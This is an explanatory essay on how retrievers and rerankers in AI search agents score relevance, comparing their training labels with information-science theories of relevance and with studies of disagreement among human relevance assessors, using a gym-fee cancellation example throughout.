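# Whose notion of relevance do retrieval components in AI agents learn?

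## How AI agents retrieve information

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use software tools. The model lacks much of the information a task requires, such as the terms of a contract, a price that changed last week, a note from an earlier conversation, or the manual for a tool. The agent gets this information by retrieval, which means selecting a few items from a large collection in response to a query. Collections can contain hundreds of millions of documents, and a language model can take in only a small number at a time, so retrieval largely determines what information the agent has to work with.

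A retriever is a model that scores every item in a collection against a query and returns the few that score highest. Many systems add a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the retriever's results. Developers train most of these models on queries paired with matching texts, and they call what the scores measure "relevance", a word with several meanings in information science.

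Suppose a person who is about to move abroad asks an agent to cancel a gym membership without paying a fee. The agent will probably send its search tool a shorter query than the full request, such as "gym cancellation policy". A query that an agent writes itself while carrying out a user's request is called a sub-query. The gym's documents contain the sentence the user needs: "Members who relocate abroad owe no early termination charge." Whether the agent retrieves that sentence depends on how the search tool scores text.

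### Matching words: BM25

The classic method is BM25, a formula that scores documents by counting query words. *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework* (Robertson and Zaragoza, 2009) explains where it comes from. Each query word that occurs in a document adds to its score, and a word that few documents contain adds more than a common one. Repeating a word raises the score by less each time. With a typical setting and a document of average length, one occurrence adds 40% of the most that word can contribute, two occurrences add 57%, and ten add 87%. BM25 also corrects for length, because long documents contain more of every word. The correction is only partial because some long documents are just wordy, but others cover more material.

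The relocation sentence shares no words with "gym cancellation policy", so its BM25 score is zero. The agent will not see it unless the index attaches the page's title to each passage and the title contains one of those words. An advertisement that uses all three words would score well.

The theory behind the formula defines relevance by what the user needs, as the user judges it. Robertson and Zaragoza treat the query as a representation of that need that is "not necessarily very good or very complete". To make relevance calculable, however, they assume that query words contribute independently of each other and that words outside the query carry no evidence either way. The agent left "abroad" out of its sub-query, so a document gets no credit for containing that word.

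BM25 is decades old and still in wide use. *Latent Terms* (2026) calls it "surprisingly competitive" with neural methods, especially when developers tune its settings to the collection.

### Comparing vectors: the bi-encoder

A bi-encoder can match a query to a document even when they share no words. It uses neural networks to turn the query and the document separately into vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers. The system then multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. A higher sum, or dot product, means a better match. Training adjusts the networks so that queries score high with the passages they are paired with in the training data.

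Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) established this design with the retriever in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. They cut Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words and computed a vector of 768 numbers for each one in advance, so the system only has to encode each incoming question and look up the closest passage vectors. They give the example of the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", which is answered by a passage that uses the word "villain". A trained encoder can place "bad guy" and "villain" near each other, while word counting has trouble matching them.

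On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the retriever built by Karpukhin and colleagues had a passage containing the answer in its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On another dataset, SQuAD, BM25 did better, at 68.8% to 63.2%. One likely reason, according to Karpukhin and colleagues, is that SQuAD's annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage and so reused its words. Which retriever scores higher on a single dataset can therefore depend partly on how people wrote the queries.

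The basic design has stayed the same, but the encoders have grown. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built the encoders in *Qwen3 Embedding* from language models, and these produce vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, depending on the model's size. Developers can also add an instruction before the query to describe the task, which changes the query's vector. The instruction could describe the user's situation too, if somebody includes it.

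For the gym sub-query, a bi-encoder has a decent chance of connecting "termination" with "cancellation" and returning the relocation sentence, but that sentence may not rank high because nothing in the sub-query is about moving. The system also compresses each passage into a vector before it has a query to compare it with, and some detail is lost. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), this often includes negation. That is a problem when the question is whether a fee applies.

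### Reading both texts together: the cross-encoder

Most rerankers are cross-encoders, which take the query and the document as one continuous text and output a single score for the pair. This lets every word of one affect how the network processes every word of the other. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) trained the language model BERT this way to estimate the probability that a passage is relevant to a query. On MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries, their reranker had a mean reciprocal rank of 36.5, compared with 16.7 for BM25. This metric is the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, counting only the top ten results and multiplied here by 100.

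Newer rerankers often use a general language model. Zhang and colleagues give theirs an instruction, a query and a document in one prompt, and score the document by how likely the model is to continue with "yes" rather than "no".

A cross-encoder cannot process documents in advance because its result depends on the query. Scoring the 21 million Wikipedia passages would take 21 million runs of the network for each search, so developers use it only on a shortlist. Nogueira and Cho describe a pipeline in which BM25 fetches about a thousand candidates, the reranker scores them, and the pipeline keeps the top ten or fifty. Shortlists of a hundred are common now. The code example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reranks 100 BM25 results and keeps ten, and *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026) also tests its rerankers on the top 100 from a bi-encoder.

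A reranker can only reorder what it gets. If BM25 made the shortlist for "gym cancellation policy", the relocation sentence is already gone.

### From a single search to a search agent

The simplest way to connect retrieval to a language model is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The system uses the user's question as the query, retrieves some documents, perhaps reranks them, and places them in the input of a language model, called the reader model, which writes the answer. *Transforming LLMs into Efficient Cross-Encoders via Knowledge Distillation for RAG Reranking* (2026) describes this pipeline with a reranker between retrieval and generation. Basic RAG retrieves only once, so the system can't try again if retrieval goes badly.

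A search agent is a language model that issues queries, reads the results and decides over several steps when to answer. Much of the design goes back to *ReAct*, in which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a language model to alternate between writing out its reasoning, taking an action such as a Wikipedia search, and receiving the result. They examined a sample of failed attempts by hand and attributed 23% to searches that returned empty or unhelpful results, after which the model struggled to recover.

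*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to run such a loop. The model first writes out its reasoning. If it lacks a piece of knowledge, it writes a sub-query between two special markers. The surrounding program detects the markers, sends the sub-query to the search engine and pastes the results into the model's text. The model then searches again or gives a final answer, and the program stops it if it reaches a maximum number of actions. The complete record of reasoning, queries, results and answer is called a trajectory. Across seven question-answering datasets, this training improved results over various RAG baselines by 41% for the larger of two models and 20% for the smaller.

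The loop works with any search tool. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) runs it on BM25, and in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) an agent searches the files directly with terminal commands, without an index. But most search agents use an off-the-shelf retriever that scores similarity of meaning, as Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic-R*, and a similar passage is not always useful. They add that a better retriever is difficult to train because datasets contain correct answers to users' questions but not to the sub-queries an agent generates during a search.

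Letting an agent search repeatedly does not always make up for a weaker retriever. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) kept the questions and documents fixed and swapped the retriever. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with the largest Qwen3 bi-encoder, and it needed slightly fewer searches with the bi-encoder (21.7 per question instead of 23.2). GPT-4.1 went from 14.6% to 35.4%. Each search returned only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each of five documents, although the documents averaged more than 5,000 words. Stronger agents have come out since then and may recover from poor results more often.

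Some developers also tell the agent to ignore what it already knows. The prompt in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) instructs the agent to search over many turns, refine its queries, and base the answer only on the retrieved documents. An agent that follows this prompt cannot mention the fee waiver unless the retriever has returned a document that mentions it.

The agent can at least judge search results by their relevance to the original question. *TRACE* (2026), an agent for searching digital archives, does this by giving the model both the original question and the current sub-question when it reviews passages. The relocation sentence would pass this review, but only if the search returned it, and a standard retriever receives only the sub-question.

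### Benchmarks and their scores

Researchers compare retrievers on benchmarks, which consist of queries, a collection of documents, and relevance labels, which are recorded judgments of whether a document is relevant to a query. BrowseComp-Plus has 830 queries and 100,195 documents. Human annotators checked the documents that supply evidence for each answer, an average of 6.1 per query. *CORE* (2026) tests search agents on a collection of 553,240,576 web documents and on a Wikipedia benchmark with 232 questions and only 388 labelled pairs of question and document.

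Nobody can read 553 million documents for every query, so nearly all query-document pairs have no label. Scoring usually counts them as irrelevant. Nogueira and Cho describe how this can go wrong in a 2017 competition, where human judges looked only at the top five passages from each entry, so a relevant passage that every system ranked lower never got a label.

Recall at k is the share of relevant documents that appear among the first k results. For search agents, researchers often extend it to the whole trajectory. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026), for instance, reports the fraction of labelled evidence documents that the agent retrieved at any point before answering.

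Recall ignores the order of the first k results. The usual measure that accounts for order is normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which needs a grade for each document, say from 0 to 3. It divides each grade by a discount that grows with rank (1 for the first result, then about 1.58, 2 and 2.32) and adds up the quotients. It then divides this total by the total for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1. *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance* (Järvelin and Kekäläinen, 2002) introduced nDCG as an estimate of what a user gains by reading down the list, although the grades come from whoever labelled the documents.

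### Four rankings of the same results

In the gym example, suppose the agent searches for "gym cancellation policy" with a bi-encoder and retrieves four passages: the gym's general policy page, the clause that waives the fee for members who relocate, an outdated version of the policy, and a promotional page from a shop selling home exercise equipment to people who are quitting their gym.

The user wants the relocation clause first, then the general policy to find out how to give notice, then the outdated policy in case it is the version they signed. The shop's page is not useful to them.

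An annotator who sees only the sub-query would find the general policy the obvious best match among the passages. The outdated policy would look nearly as good, since the sub-query doesn't specify the current version. The relocation clause would look less relevant because it covers just one exception.

The natural way to measure a passage's relevance for the reader model is by how much it improves the model's answer compared with having no passage. The clause helps most, the general policy helps some, and the shop's page makes no difference. The outdated policy could make the answer worse, because the model may repeat a fee that no longer applies. The shop wants its own page ranked first and has no reason to care about the rest.

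| Passage | User | Annotator with the sub-query only | Effect on the reader model's answer | The shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General policy page | 2 | 1 | 2 | no preference |
| Relocation clause | 1 | 3 | 1 | no preference |
| Outdated policy | 3 | 2 | 4 | no preference |
| Shop's promotional page | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the retriever returned the passages in the annotator's order, and each person's first choice gets a grade of 3, the second 2, the third 1 and the last 0. With the annotator's grades, nDCG is a perfect 1. With the user's grades, the same list scores 2/1 + 1/1.58 + 3/2 + 0/2.32, or about 4.13. The best possible order scores 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2 + 0/2.32, or about 4.76, so nDCG drops to 0.87. If each person's top two passages count as relevant, recall at 2 falls further, from 100% with the annotator's labels to 50% with the user's. The retriever's top two leave out the passage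 that would have saved the user the fee.

The same retriever produced both sets of scores. A developer who had only the annotator's labels would see a perfect result and no reason to fix anything. Training similarly rewards a retriever for reproducing the judgments in its training data, so the ranking it learns depends on whose judgments those are.

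## Theory: what information science means by relevance

Information scientists have disagreed since the 1950s about whose judgment of relevance should count. In 1959 Brian Vickery separated "relevance to a subject" from "user relevance", which depends on what the searcher needs. In the gym example, the annotator who had only the words "gym cancellation policy" graded the passages by subject, while the user graded them by whether they would help in leaving the gym without paying.

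Nearly all of the many definitions that followed fit a template that Tefko Saracevic proposed in 1975 and revisited in a long literature review (Saracevic, 2007). It defines relevance as the degree of some relation between an item and something on the searcher's side, as determined by a judge. That something may be a query, a request or an unexpressed need, and the judge may be the user or somebody else. The definitions differ mostly in what they relate the item to and who judges the relation.

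### Cooper: relevance as logic

In *A Definition of Relevance for Information Retrieval* (1971), William Cooper tried to define relevance independently of anyone's opinion of the document. He started with yes-or-no questions and turned each into a pair of opposite statements. For the gym user, the pair would be "This member owes a termination charge" and "This member owes no termination charge".

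The collection is a set of sentences too. Some groups of stored sentences logically imply one of the two statements. Cooper calls such a group a minimal premise set if taking any sentence out of it breaks the inference. A stored sentence is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal premise set for either statement, and a document is relevant if it contains at least one such sentence. Mizzaro, in *How many relevances in information retrieval* (1998), condenses the definition into a formula for a sentence s and a statement r, where ⊨ means "logically implies":

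relevant(s, r) if and only if some set M exists such that s ∈ M, M ⊨ r, and M without s ⊭ r

Suppose the collection contains three sentences:

1. Members who relocate abroad owe no termination charge.
2. This member is relocating abroad.
3. The gym opens at six.

Sentences 1 and 2 together imply that the member owes nothing, and neither implies it alone, so both are relevant. Sentence 3, which gives the opening hours, is irrelevant because adding or removing it changes nothing. The outdated policy reads "Every member who cancels early owes a termination charge". Together with the fact that this member is cancelling early, it implies the opposite answer, so it is relevant too, because the definition does not require premises to be true.

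Sentence 2 is a problem because no gym's website would contain it. The fact is either in the user's message to the agent or known only to the user. Without it, sentence 1 implies nothing about this member, so under a strict reading of Cooper's definition sentence 1 is irrelevant, even though it is the clause that would save the user the fee. Sentence 1 would be relevant to a question that mentioned the move ("Does a member who relocates abroad owe a charge?"), because it answers that question directly, but the agent's sub-query left the move out.

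Cooper distinguished relevance from utility, which is whether a document is worth having. Utility also depends on factors such as the document's quality and credibility, and whether the reader already knows its contents. In papers from 1973, he argued that researchers should evaluate retrieval systems by utility, measured as the user's own satisfaction. Soergel, in *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin* (1976), replied that improvement in the user's task performance is a much better measure. The difference matters with agents. If an agent reports that the charge is unavoidable, pays it and closes the membership within a minute, the user may be perfectly satisfied because they never heard of the waiver.

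The two also disagreed about recall. Cooper thought it meaningless as a measure on its own. Soergel considered how recall affects task performance and argued that it is unimportant or even harmful in many searches but vital in others. For example, a user can contest one charge with a single clause, but needs every passage about charges to be sure that no other charge applies.

### Wilson: relevance to a situation

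Patrick Wilson's *Situational Relevance* (1973) builds on Cooper by adding the person's stock of information and goals. An item is situationally relevant if, together with what the person already knows, it helps to answer a question that the person cares about. Wilson also allows inductive reasoning, so an item can be relevant without proving an answer. For example, if a user wants a charge waived, a forum post in which somebody got the same charge waived by showing a plane ticket doesn't prove that the user can get a waiver, but it is evidence that the user could too.

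On this definition, the relocation clause is relevant to the user who is moving and irrelevant to a member who is quitting because of a bad knee. Their agents might both send the same sub-query, and an annotator who sees only that sub-query cannot tell the two people apart.

By "situation", Wilson means the situation as the person sees it, and the person can be wrong. Suppose the waiver covers only members who give notice before leaving the country, and the user doesn't know about the deadline. A page about notice periods matters a great deal to the user's real situation, but the user might well discard it. Mizzaro accordingly classes Wilson's notion as relevance to the need a person perceives, and notes that Wilson distinguished it from relevance to the real need.

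### Saracevic's five manifestations

Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, sorted the accumulated notions into five "manifestations", each of them a relation between texts and something different.

System relevance is the relation between a query and the texts that a particular algorithm retrieves for it. For the query "gym cancellation policy", the relocation clause has no system relevance under BM25, which scores it zero, and probably a fair amount under a bi-encoder. In the later review, Saracevic rejects the argument that system relevance is always perfect because a system returns whatever its own rules select. Different algorithms return different texts for the same query, and the purpose of evaluation is to compare them.

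Topical relevance is a match of subject, judged by what Saracevic calls "aboutness". The general policy page, the outdated policy and the relocation clause are all about cancelling a gym membership. The shop's advertisement for people quitting their gym is loosely about it too.

Cognitive relevance, or pertinence, relates a text to what the user knows. Its criteria include novelty, informativeness and information quality. If the user read the general policy page before asking the agent, the page is still as topical but has lost most of its cognitive relevance.

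In this list, situational relevance means usefulness for the task or decision at hand. Saracevic equates it with utility and, unlike Wilson, does not restrict it to the situation as the person sees it. The relocation clause ranks first by this definition because it decides whether the user should contest the charge.

Motivational relevance relates a text to the user's intentions and goals, and satisfaction is one of its criteria. The later review calls it affective relevance and adds emotions. Two people with the same contract and moving date can have different goals. One may want to save the money, while the other wants to be done with the gym by Friday and would gladly pay to avoid collecting proof of a new address. For the second person, a page with a "pay and cancel now" button may be worth more than the waiver. The user in the example said they didn't want to pay, but people often leave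 such preferences out of a request.

Saracevic argues that none of the five kinds of relevance should count as the only real one, because each depends on the others. For instance, people usually judge topical relevance from whatever a system has retrieved for them, and their motives probably govern most of their other judgments. He complains that researchers had nonetheless split into one camp that built systems and ignored users and another that studied users and ignored systems.

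According to Saracevic, two benchmark scores, recall and precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant), measure how well the system's relevance agrees with relevance as judged by a user or someone standing in for the user. The same ranking of the gym passages therefore scored differently with the annotator's labels than with the user's.

### Mizzaro: how far a label lies from the need

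The five manifestations are named but not positioned relative to each other. Mizzaro tries to position them, starting with the example of a student whose professor has assigned a paper on practical applications of artificial intelligence to information filtering. The student has only a vague idea of filtering and takes it to mean information retrieval. At the library, the student asks for documents about applications of artificial intelligence to information retrieval, leaving out "practical", and an intermediary enters the query "artificial intelligence AND information retrieval". But the student first needs a document that explains filtering. A document that matches the query perfectly can therefore be useless for the paper.

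The example contains four representations of the user's problem: the real information need, the need as the user perceives it, the user's request in ordinary language, and the query that goes into the system. An agent does the intermediary's job, with the user's message as the request and the sub-query as the query.

This is one of four dimensions. The second is the resource that the judge or system compares with the problem. It can be a surrogate (a title, an abstract or some other stand-in for the document), the document itself, or the information a person takes from reading it. The agents in BrowseComp-Plus had something close to surrogates, because their searches returned only the opening of each document. The third dimension is time, because needs and queries change during a search. The fourth consists of three components: the topic, the task for which the person wants the documents,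 and the context, which covers everything else that affects the search, such as what the person already knows. Relevance can concern one, two or all three of these components, which gives seven combinations. Three kinds of resource, four representations and seven combinations make 84 kinds of relevance at any one moment.

Mizzaro then orders these kinds of relevance. From lowest to highest, the first dimension goes from surrogate to document to information, and the second from query to request to perceived need to real need. Later times rank above earlier ones, and a set of components ranks above any smaller set it contains. One kind of relevance ranks below another if it is no higher on any dimension and lower on at least one. The highest kind, which is the one the user cares about, is the relevance of the information received to the real need, at the end of the search, for topic, task and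 context together.

The number of steps up to that point roughly indicates how far a label is from the user's need. Mizzaro counts steps between resources and between representations. The table counts components the same way but leaves out time. It treats a vector as a surrogate and a passage as a document.

| What produces the label or score | Resource | Representation | Components | Steps to the top |
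|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder comparing vectors | surrogate | query | topic | 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 |
| Annotator with the passage and the sub-query | document | query | topic | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 |
| Annotator with the passage and the user's message, grading for the task | document | request | topic, task | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |
| User who has read the passage | information | perceived need | all three | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 |

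Showing annotators the user's message removes one step, and asking them to grade usefulness for the task removes another, but the second change depends on the first. Mizzaro distinguishes the relevance a judge is trying to assess from the evidence the judge has. Guidelines can tell annotators to grade usefulness to the user, but annotators who see only the query "gym cancellation policy" must guess what the user is trying to do.

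Mizzaro places the labels from two of the field's classic evaluations near the bottom of the order: the Cranfield experiments (British tests of indexing methods from around 1960) and TREC (run by the US standards institute NIST since 1992). These labels record only the topical relevance of a surrogate to a query or, at best, to a request, because relevance is harder to measure the closer the measurement comes to what the user really needs. Mizzaro also argues that the request is the highest representation that a retrieval system can handle with certainty, since the two above it are not written down anywhere. A search tool that receives only the agent's sub-query works one level below that limit.

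Saracevic accepts the classification but doubts that it forms a space, because nobody can derive distances from it. That seems right, since the steps are not equal in size and some pairs of labels have no order. For example, one judge might read the whole document but see only the query, while another knows the whole request but sees only the title. Neither ranks above the other, so a developer can't use the framework to decide which judge to hire.

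Mizzaro concedes that measuring distance properly would require experiments, and the examples in the paper suggest that a step can make a large difference or none. If a database holds equal numbers of books, journal articles and conference papers, and the user's task calls for books, then about two of every three items returned by a system that matches only the topic will be useless. Modelling the task could ideally triple the system's precision. Regazzi, however, compared judgments of topic alone with judgments of topic, task and context together, both based on surrogates and requests, and found no significant difference.

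### Harter and Hjørland: one mind or a whole field

Harter (1992), in *Psychological relevance and information science*, applied Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of conversation to retrieval. Sperber and Wilson wanted to explain how hearers pick out what matters in what they are told. In their theory, an input is more relevant to a person at a given moment the more worthwhile changes it makes to their beliefs and the less effort it takes to process. The most important kind of change is a conclusion that follows from the input and the person's existing beliefs together, but from neither alone.

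A user who knows about the move and reads the relocation clause can conclude "I owe nothing". It is the same inference as in Cooper's definition, but it now takes place in somebody's head, and this has two consequences. False conclusions don't count as worthwhile, so the outdated policy loses the relevance that it had for Cooper. Effort does count, so the clause is less relevant on page 14 of a contract than on a card at the front desk. (An agent that reads the contract for the user takes over most of this effort.)

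Harter describes an information need as the searcher's current state of mind, which changes with every relevant item the searcher finds, and considers it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to put into words. In Harter's own research, several documents that turned up by other routes proved relevant after some thought, but a search using a written paragraph describing the need could not have retrieved them. If needs generally work this way, a relevance label starts to go out of date as soon as the user reads the next document.

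In *Relevance reconsidered*, Saracevic objects that the theory fits only poorly defined needs, although studies have also found well-defined ones. The gym user's need looks well defined. It may grow once the user learns that the gym requires proof of the move, but it is unlikely to disappear. The later review adds that Harter's version of the theory had never been tested.

Harter also rejected the idea that a relevant document has to be on topic. Soergel took the opposite view in 1994 and defined three nested notions. A document is topically relevant if it could in principle help to answer the question, pertinent if the user can also understand and use it, and useful if it also tells the user something new. Whether this works depends on how broadly one defines the topic. A consulate's page about registering a new foreign address has nothing to do with gyms, but the user may need the certificate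 to get the waiver. No subject match would have revealed the connections that Don Swanson and Neil Smalheiser found between medical findings in unrelated literatures. Saracevic reports that clinical tests later confirmed these connections.

Birger Hjørland argues in *Epistemology and the Socio-Cognitive Perspective in Information Science* (2002) that what counts as relevant to a question depends on theories about the subject. People mostly adopt these theories from a field, often without noticing, so Hjørland objects to locating relevance in an individual mind. The paper compares four schools of thought about knowledge. Empiricists treat observations as the relevant evidence, rationalists look for arguments and formal models, historicists look for the background from which the ideas developed, and pragmatists look for information about goals and consequences. Researchers from these schools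 might therefore want different documents to fill the same gap in their knowledge.

Whether a termination charge is binding is partly a question of law. Someone who knows consumer law might first look for rules on unfair contract terms, since nobody needs a waiver for a charge the gym can't enforce. A user who has never heard of such rules wouldn't search for them, and might discard a page about them as off topic. In another article from 2002, Hjørland and Frank Sejer Christensen define a thing as relevant to a task if it makes reaching the task's goal more likely. Under this definition, a user can be mistaken about what is relevant.

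This does not mean experts should do all the labelling. Experts from different schools of thought disagree, so each expert's grades reflect that expert's theory. A consumer lawyer also cannot know whether a particular user would rather pay than argue.

### The probability ranking principle

Search engines need a rule for turning estimates of relevance into a ranked list. Stephen Robertson's *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (1977) sets out the standard one. A system should rank documents by decreasing probability of relevance to the user who submitted the request, estimating these probabilities as accurately as it can from the data it has. Its results will then be the best that those data allow.

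The expected number of relevant documents among the first k results is the sum of their probabilities of relevance, and this sum is largest when the system picks the k most probable documents. Since that holds for every k, sorting by probability is best wherever the reader stops.

The argument assumes that a document is either relevant or not, that the probabilities are accurate, and that one document's relevance does not depend on which others the person has already seen. The last assumption often fails. Suppose 100 people's agents each send the sub-query "gym cancellation policy" and read two results. Seventy of the people only want to know how to cancel, and either the policy page or a help page that repeats it would tell them. The other thirty are moving abroad and need the relocation clause.

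The probabilities of relevance are 0.7 for the policy page, 0.7 for the help page and 0.3 for the clause, so the principle puts the two redundant pages on top. This gives an average of 1.4 relevant passages per search, the highest possible with two results, but thirty people get nothing they need. Replacing the help page with the clause lowers the average to 1.0 but gives all hundred people something they need. Robertson's paper includes a counterexample of this type from Cooper.

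The phrase "whatever data it has" matters even more for agents, because the search tool may receive only the sub-query. In that case, 0.3 is the correct probability for the clause, even if the person behind this search is certainly moving, and a flawless system would still rank the clause last of the three. If the query mentioned the move, the probability would be close to 1.

The principle does not specify which kind of relevance the probabilities refer to. The same proof applies whether a system ranks passages by the probability that an annotator would call them on topic or by the probability that they would save the user money. Nogueira and Cho's reranker estimates how likely a passage is to carry a positive label in data like its training data, so any guarantee from the principle applies to relevance as those labels define it.

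### Who can judge when an agent does the reading

Most of these theories assume that the person who needs information also reads the documents. An agent's user typically sees only the final answer and has no occasion to grade passages, so some of the labels below would take extra work to collect. The table leaves out a newer notion of relevance, a passage's effect on the reader model's answer, which concerns a model rather than a person.

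| Notion | Who is entitled to judge | Label that would record it when an agent searches |
|---|---|---|
| System relevance (Saracevic) | Nobody; the algorithm's output settles it | The retriever's score or rank for the sub-query |
| Topical relevance | Anyone who understands the subject | An annotator's grade for a passage, given the sub-query |
| Logical relevance (Cooper) | Anyone who can check the inference | A mark on each passage without which an inference to either answer fails |
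| Cognitive or psychological relevance (Saracevic, Harter) | The user, at that moment | The user's note on what was new and understandable, made while reading the passage |
| Situational relevance as the person sees it (Wilson) | The user | The user's grade for a passage, given the task and what the user knows |
| Utility as task performance (Soergel) | Anyone who can check the outcome | Whether the gym waived the charge, compared with a run without the passage |
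| Motivational or affective relevance (Saracevic) | The user | The user's satisfaction once the task is over |
| Relevance within a domain (Hjørland) | People who know the field, who may disagree | A specialist's grade, with a note of the theory or school behind it |

Definitions like these can show that two labels measure different things, a difference that more annotators or clearer guidelines will not remove. We can't learn from them what a trained retriever computes. Useful passages are often on topic, so a retriever trained only on topical labels may still find many of them. When the most topical passage is also the most useful, a retriever that learned topic and one that learned usefulness will both rank it first. Telling them apart requires test cases where the most topical passage is not the most useful, as with the general policy page and the relocation clause.

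## Studies of human judges and searchers

People disagreed over relevance labels before computers did the searching. In a comparison that Cloyd Gull reported in 1956, experts in two rival indexing systems searched the same collection of military technical reports. Each group rejected more than 30% of the results as wrong. The two groups never agreed on which documents were relevant, and the organizers cancelled further tests.

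In the first series of Cyril Cleverdon's Cranfield experiments, the author of a document supplied the search terms, and a search succeeded only if it returned that document. This was easy to score but gave no credit for finding other good papers on the subject. In the second series, people judged which documents in the collection were relevant to each question. The resulting collection, published in 1967, contained 1,398 abstracts, 225 questions and the relevance judgments. Anyone could then use it to score a new system without asking people what they needed.

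### How TREC makes a label

TREC applied the same idea to collections too large for anyone to read in full. Voorhees describes the procedure in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. An assessor first writes a topic. In the 1990s, a topic typically had a title of two or three words, a description of about 20 words, and a longer narrative explaining what counts as relevant. (One description reads "What countries import Cuban sugar?") Research groups run their systems on the topic and submit their top 1,000 documents. NIST merges the top 100 from each system into a pool, removes duplicates, and sorts the pool by document number, so the assessor can't tell which system found a document or how high it ranked. The assessor then marks each document as relevant or not.

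The assessor is the closest thing this procedure has to a user, but no one involved actually needs to import sugar. Voorhees acknowledges that the method assumes that a match of topic can stand in for relevance, that all relevant documents are equally desirable, that one document's relevance does not depend on the others, that the need never changes, and that one set of judgments represents all users. The method therefore leaves out the purpose of the search and what the person already knows or has just read. If the gym user's request became a topic like this, the relocation clause and a page repeating the general policy could both be labeled "relevant", and a system would get equal credit for retrieving either one.

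The pool can also miss relevant documents, which then count as irrelevant. Justin Zobel found in 1998 that TREC's labels were incomplete, but that the missing relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems, so the gaps did not favour the systems that had contributed to the pools. This is less reassuring for very large collections. According to a presentation at the evaluation forum CLEF (2020), the number of documents containing a topic's words grows with the collection while the depth of the pool stays the same, so the pool fills up with documents that match on words. A passage like the relocation clause, which shares no words with "gym cancellation policy", might never reach an assessor unless some contributing system matched on meaning.

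Researchers accepted these losses for practical reasons. Voorhees (2002) argues in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* that fixed labels give more control and statistical power than user studies, at a lower cost. In *On Test Collections for Adaptive Information Retrieval*, Voorhees describes the laboratory task as necessary but not sufficient for users' tasks.

### How much judges disagree

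Judges rate the same document differently when they imagine a different use for it. In *OPENING THE BLACK BOX OF ‘RELEVANCE’*, Cuadra and Katter (1967) had 140 judges rate nine abstracts for relevance to several short statements of what somebody needed. The judges then rated the same abstracts against the same statements again, each assuming one of fourteen intended uses. The assumed use had a marked effect on the ratings.

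Judges sometimes disagree, even when they are careful, because they imagine different searchers. One may picture a person about to move abroad, and another a journalist writing about gym contracts. Cuadra and Katter hoped that further work would show when one person can accurately simulate another's intended use. The judges in their experiment were only pretending to have a purpose, so it is good evidence that ratings respond to a purpose, but much weaker evidence that they would match the ratings of someone who really had that purpose.

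*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reports the best-known measurement of disagreement between assessors. For 48 topics from the fourth TREC, two further assessors independently judged a sample of the documents that the original assessor had judged. NIST used 14 assessors in all. The usual measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both assessors call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. Overlap was between 0.42 and 0.49, depending on which two sets of judgments are compared.

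Suppose two assessors each mark 100 documents as relevant and 65 of them are the same. Together they marked 135 different documents, so the overlap is 65/135, or 0.48. Treating one assessor as a search system and the other as the judge gives 65% precision at 65% recall. Voorhees called this level a practical upper bound on retrieval performance, because humans agree with each other no better than that.

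In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, Cormack and Grossman (2017) point to later published results considerably above 65% for systems that learn from relevance feedback while a person reviews documents. A likely reason is that a system can learn one reviewer's habits from that reviewer's labels, which a second human assessor never sees. If so, a very high score may mean that a system predicts a particular judge's labels well.

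### Why rankings can be stable anyway

Developers mostly use test collections to find out which of two systems is better, and disagreement between assessors had very little effect on that comparison. Voorhees scored the same systems with different combinations of the assessors' judgments and compared the resulting rankings. NIST reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between the rankings. Tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, 0.938 means that about 3 pairs in 100 switch places. NIST reports similar results with other queries, measures, and types of assessor, and with group judgments in place of individual ones.

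A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose system A returns nine borderline passages per query and system B returns six. Two assessors each independently accept two thirds of borderline passages. On average, both accept the same 4/9 of the passages and at least one accepts 8/9, so their overlap is only 0.5. But each assessor still finds an average of six relevant passages per query from A and four from B. Chance might reverse the order on a single query, but its effects mostly average out over 48 queries, and both assessors put A first.

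The strongest argument for fixed labels is that they still allow a fair comparison between systems, even though the absolute scores mean little. A strict assessor lowers every system's score.

The calculation depends on the assessors' disagreements being unrelated to which system found the passage, and it does not correct mistakes that all the assessors share. Suppose A is good at finding general policy pages and B is good at finding exceptions. Assessors who see only "gym cancellation policy" may disagree about the outdated version, but none of them knows that the user is moving. Adding a hundred more assessors would make A's lead look more solid, but the user would still be better off with B. In the TREC experiment, different assessors judged against the same written topic, so the experiment could not detect this kind of error.

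Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the experiment on a newer benchmark, TREC Deep Learning 2019. It has 43 queries from Bing's search logs, with no description or narrative, and four grades of relevance. Eight academics who work on retrieval made the new judgments, with two assigned to each query. Overlap on the exact grades was 0.15, but it rose to roughly the level of the 2000 study when the grades were reduced to "relevant" and "not relevant". Tau was 0.897, so about 5 in 100 pairs of systems switched places.

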